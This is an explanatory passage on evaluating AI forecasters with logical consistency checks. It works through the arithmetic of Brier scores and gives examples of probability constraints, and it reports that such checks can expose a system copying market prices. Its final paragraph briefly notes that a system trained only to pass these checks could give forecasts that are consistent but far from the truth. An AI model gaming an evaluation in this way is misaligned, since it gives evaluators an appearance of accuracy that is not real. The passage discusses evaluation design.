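Some forecasting errors can be detected before the outcome is known. If a forecaster gives a 60% chance that the bank will cut rates and, asked separately, a 50% chance that it will not, the two add up to 110%. Someone could sell it contracts on both answers for $1.10 and pay out exactly $1 whatever the bank does, for a guaranteed profit of 10 cents. In 2024, Daniel Paleka, Florian Tramèr and colleagues proposed using this kind of guaranteed profit to measure the inconsistency of AI forecasters, and found that more consistent models tended to have better Brier scores.

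There is a mathematical reason to expect some connection. Lowering both forecasts by five points, to 55% and 45%, makes them add up to 100%. The sum of the two squared errors then falls from 0.41 to 0.405 if the bank cuts, and from 0.61 to 0.605 if it does not. The consistent pair is better by 0.005 in either case, a small gain because the inconsistency was small.

Other checks use the same principle:

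- A cut by June cannot be more likely than a cut by December.
- The chance of a cut and a strike together cannot exceed the chance of either one.
- The chance of both must equal the chance of a cut times the chance of a strike if there is a cut.

A consistency check tests forecasts against logic instead of a market price. It works on private questions and on events decades away, and an evaluator can run thousands of checks in a day. It can also expose some copying. Suppose markets price the cut at 80% and the strike at 50%, but no market covers the two together. The probability that both happen must lie between 30% and 50%, so a system that copies the cut's 80% price for the combined question fails immediately.

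But a forecaster with no information about the events can easily pass consistency checks. One that always gives 30% to a cut and 70% to no cut is perfectly consistent on that pair, and so is one that copies two market prices that add up to 100%. A system trained only to pass such checks could produce forecasts that are perfectly consistent with each other but all far from the truth.
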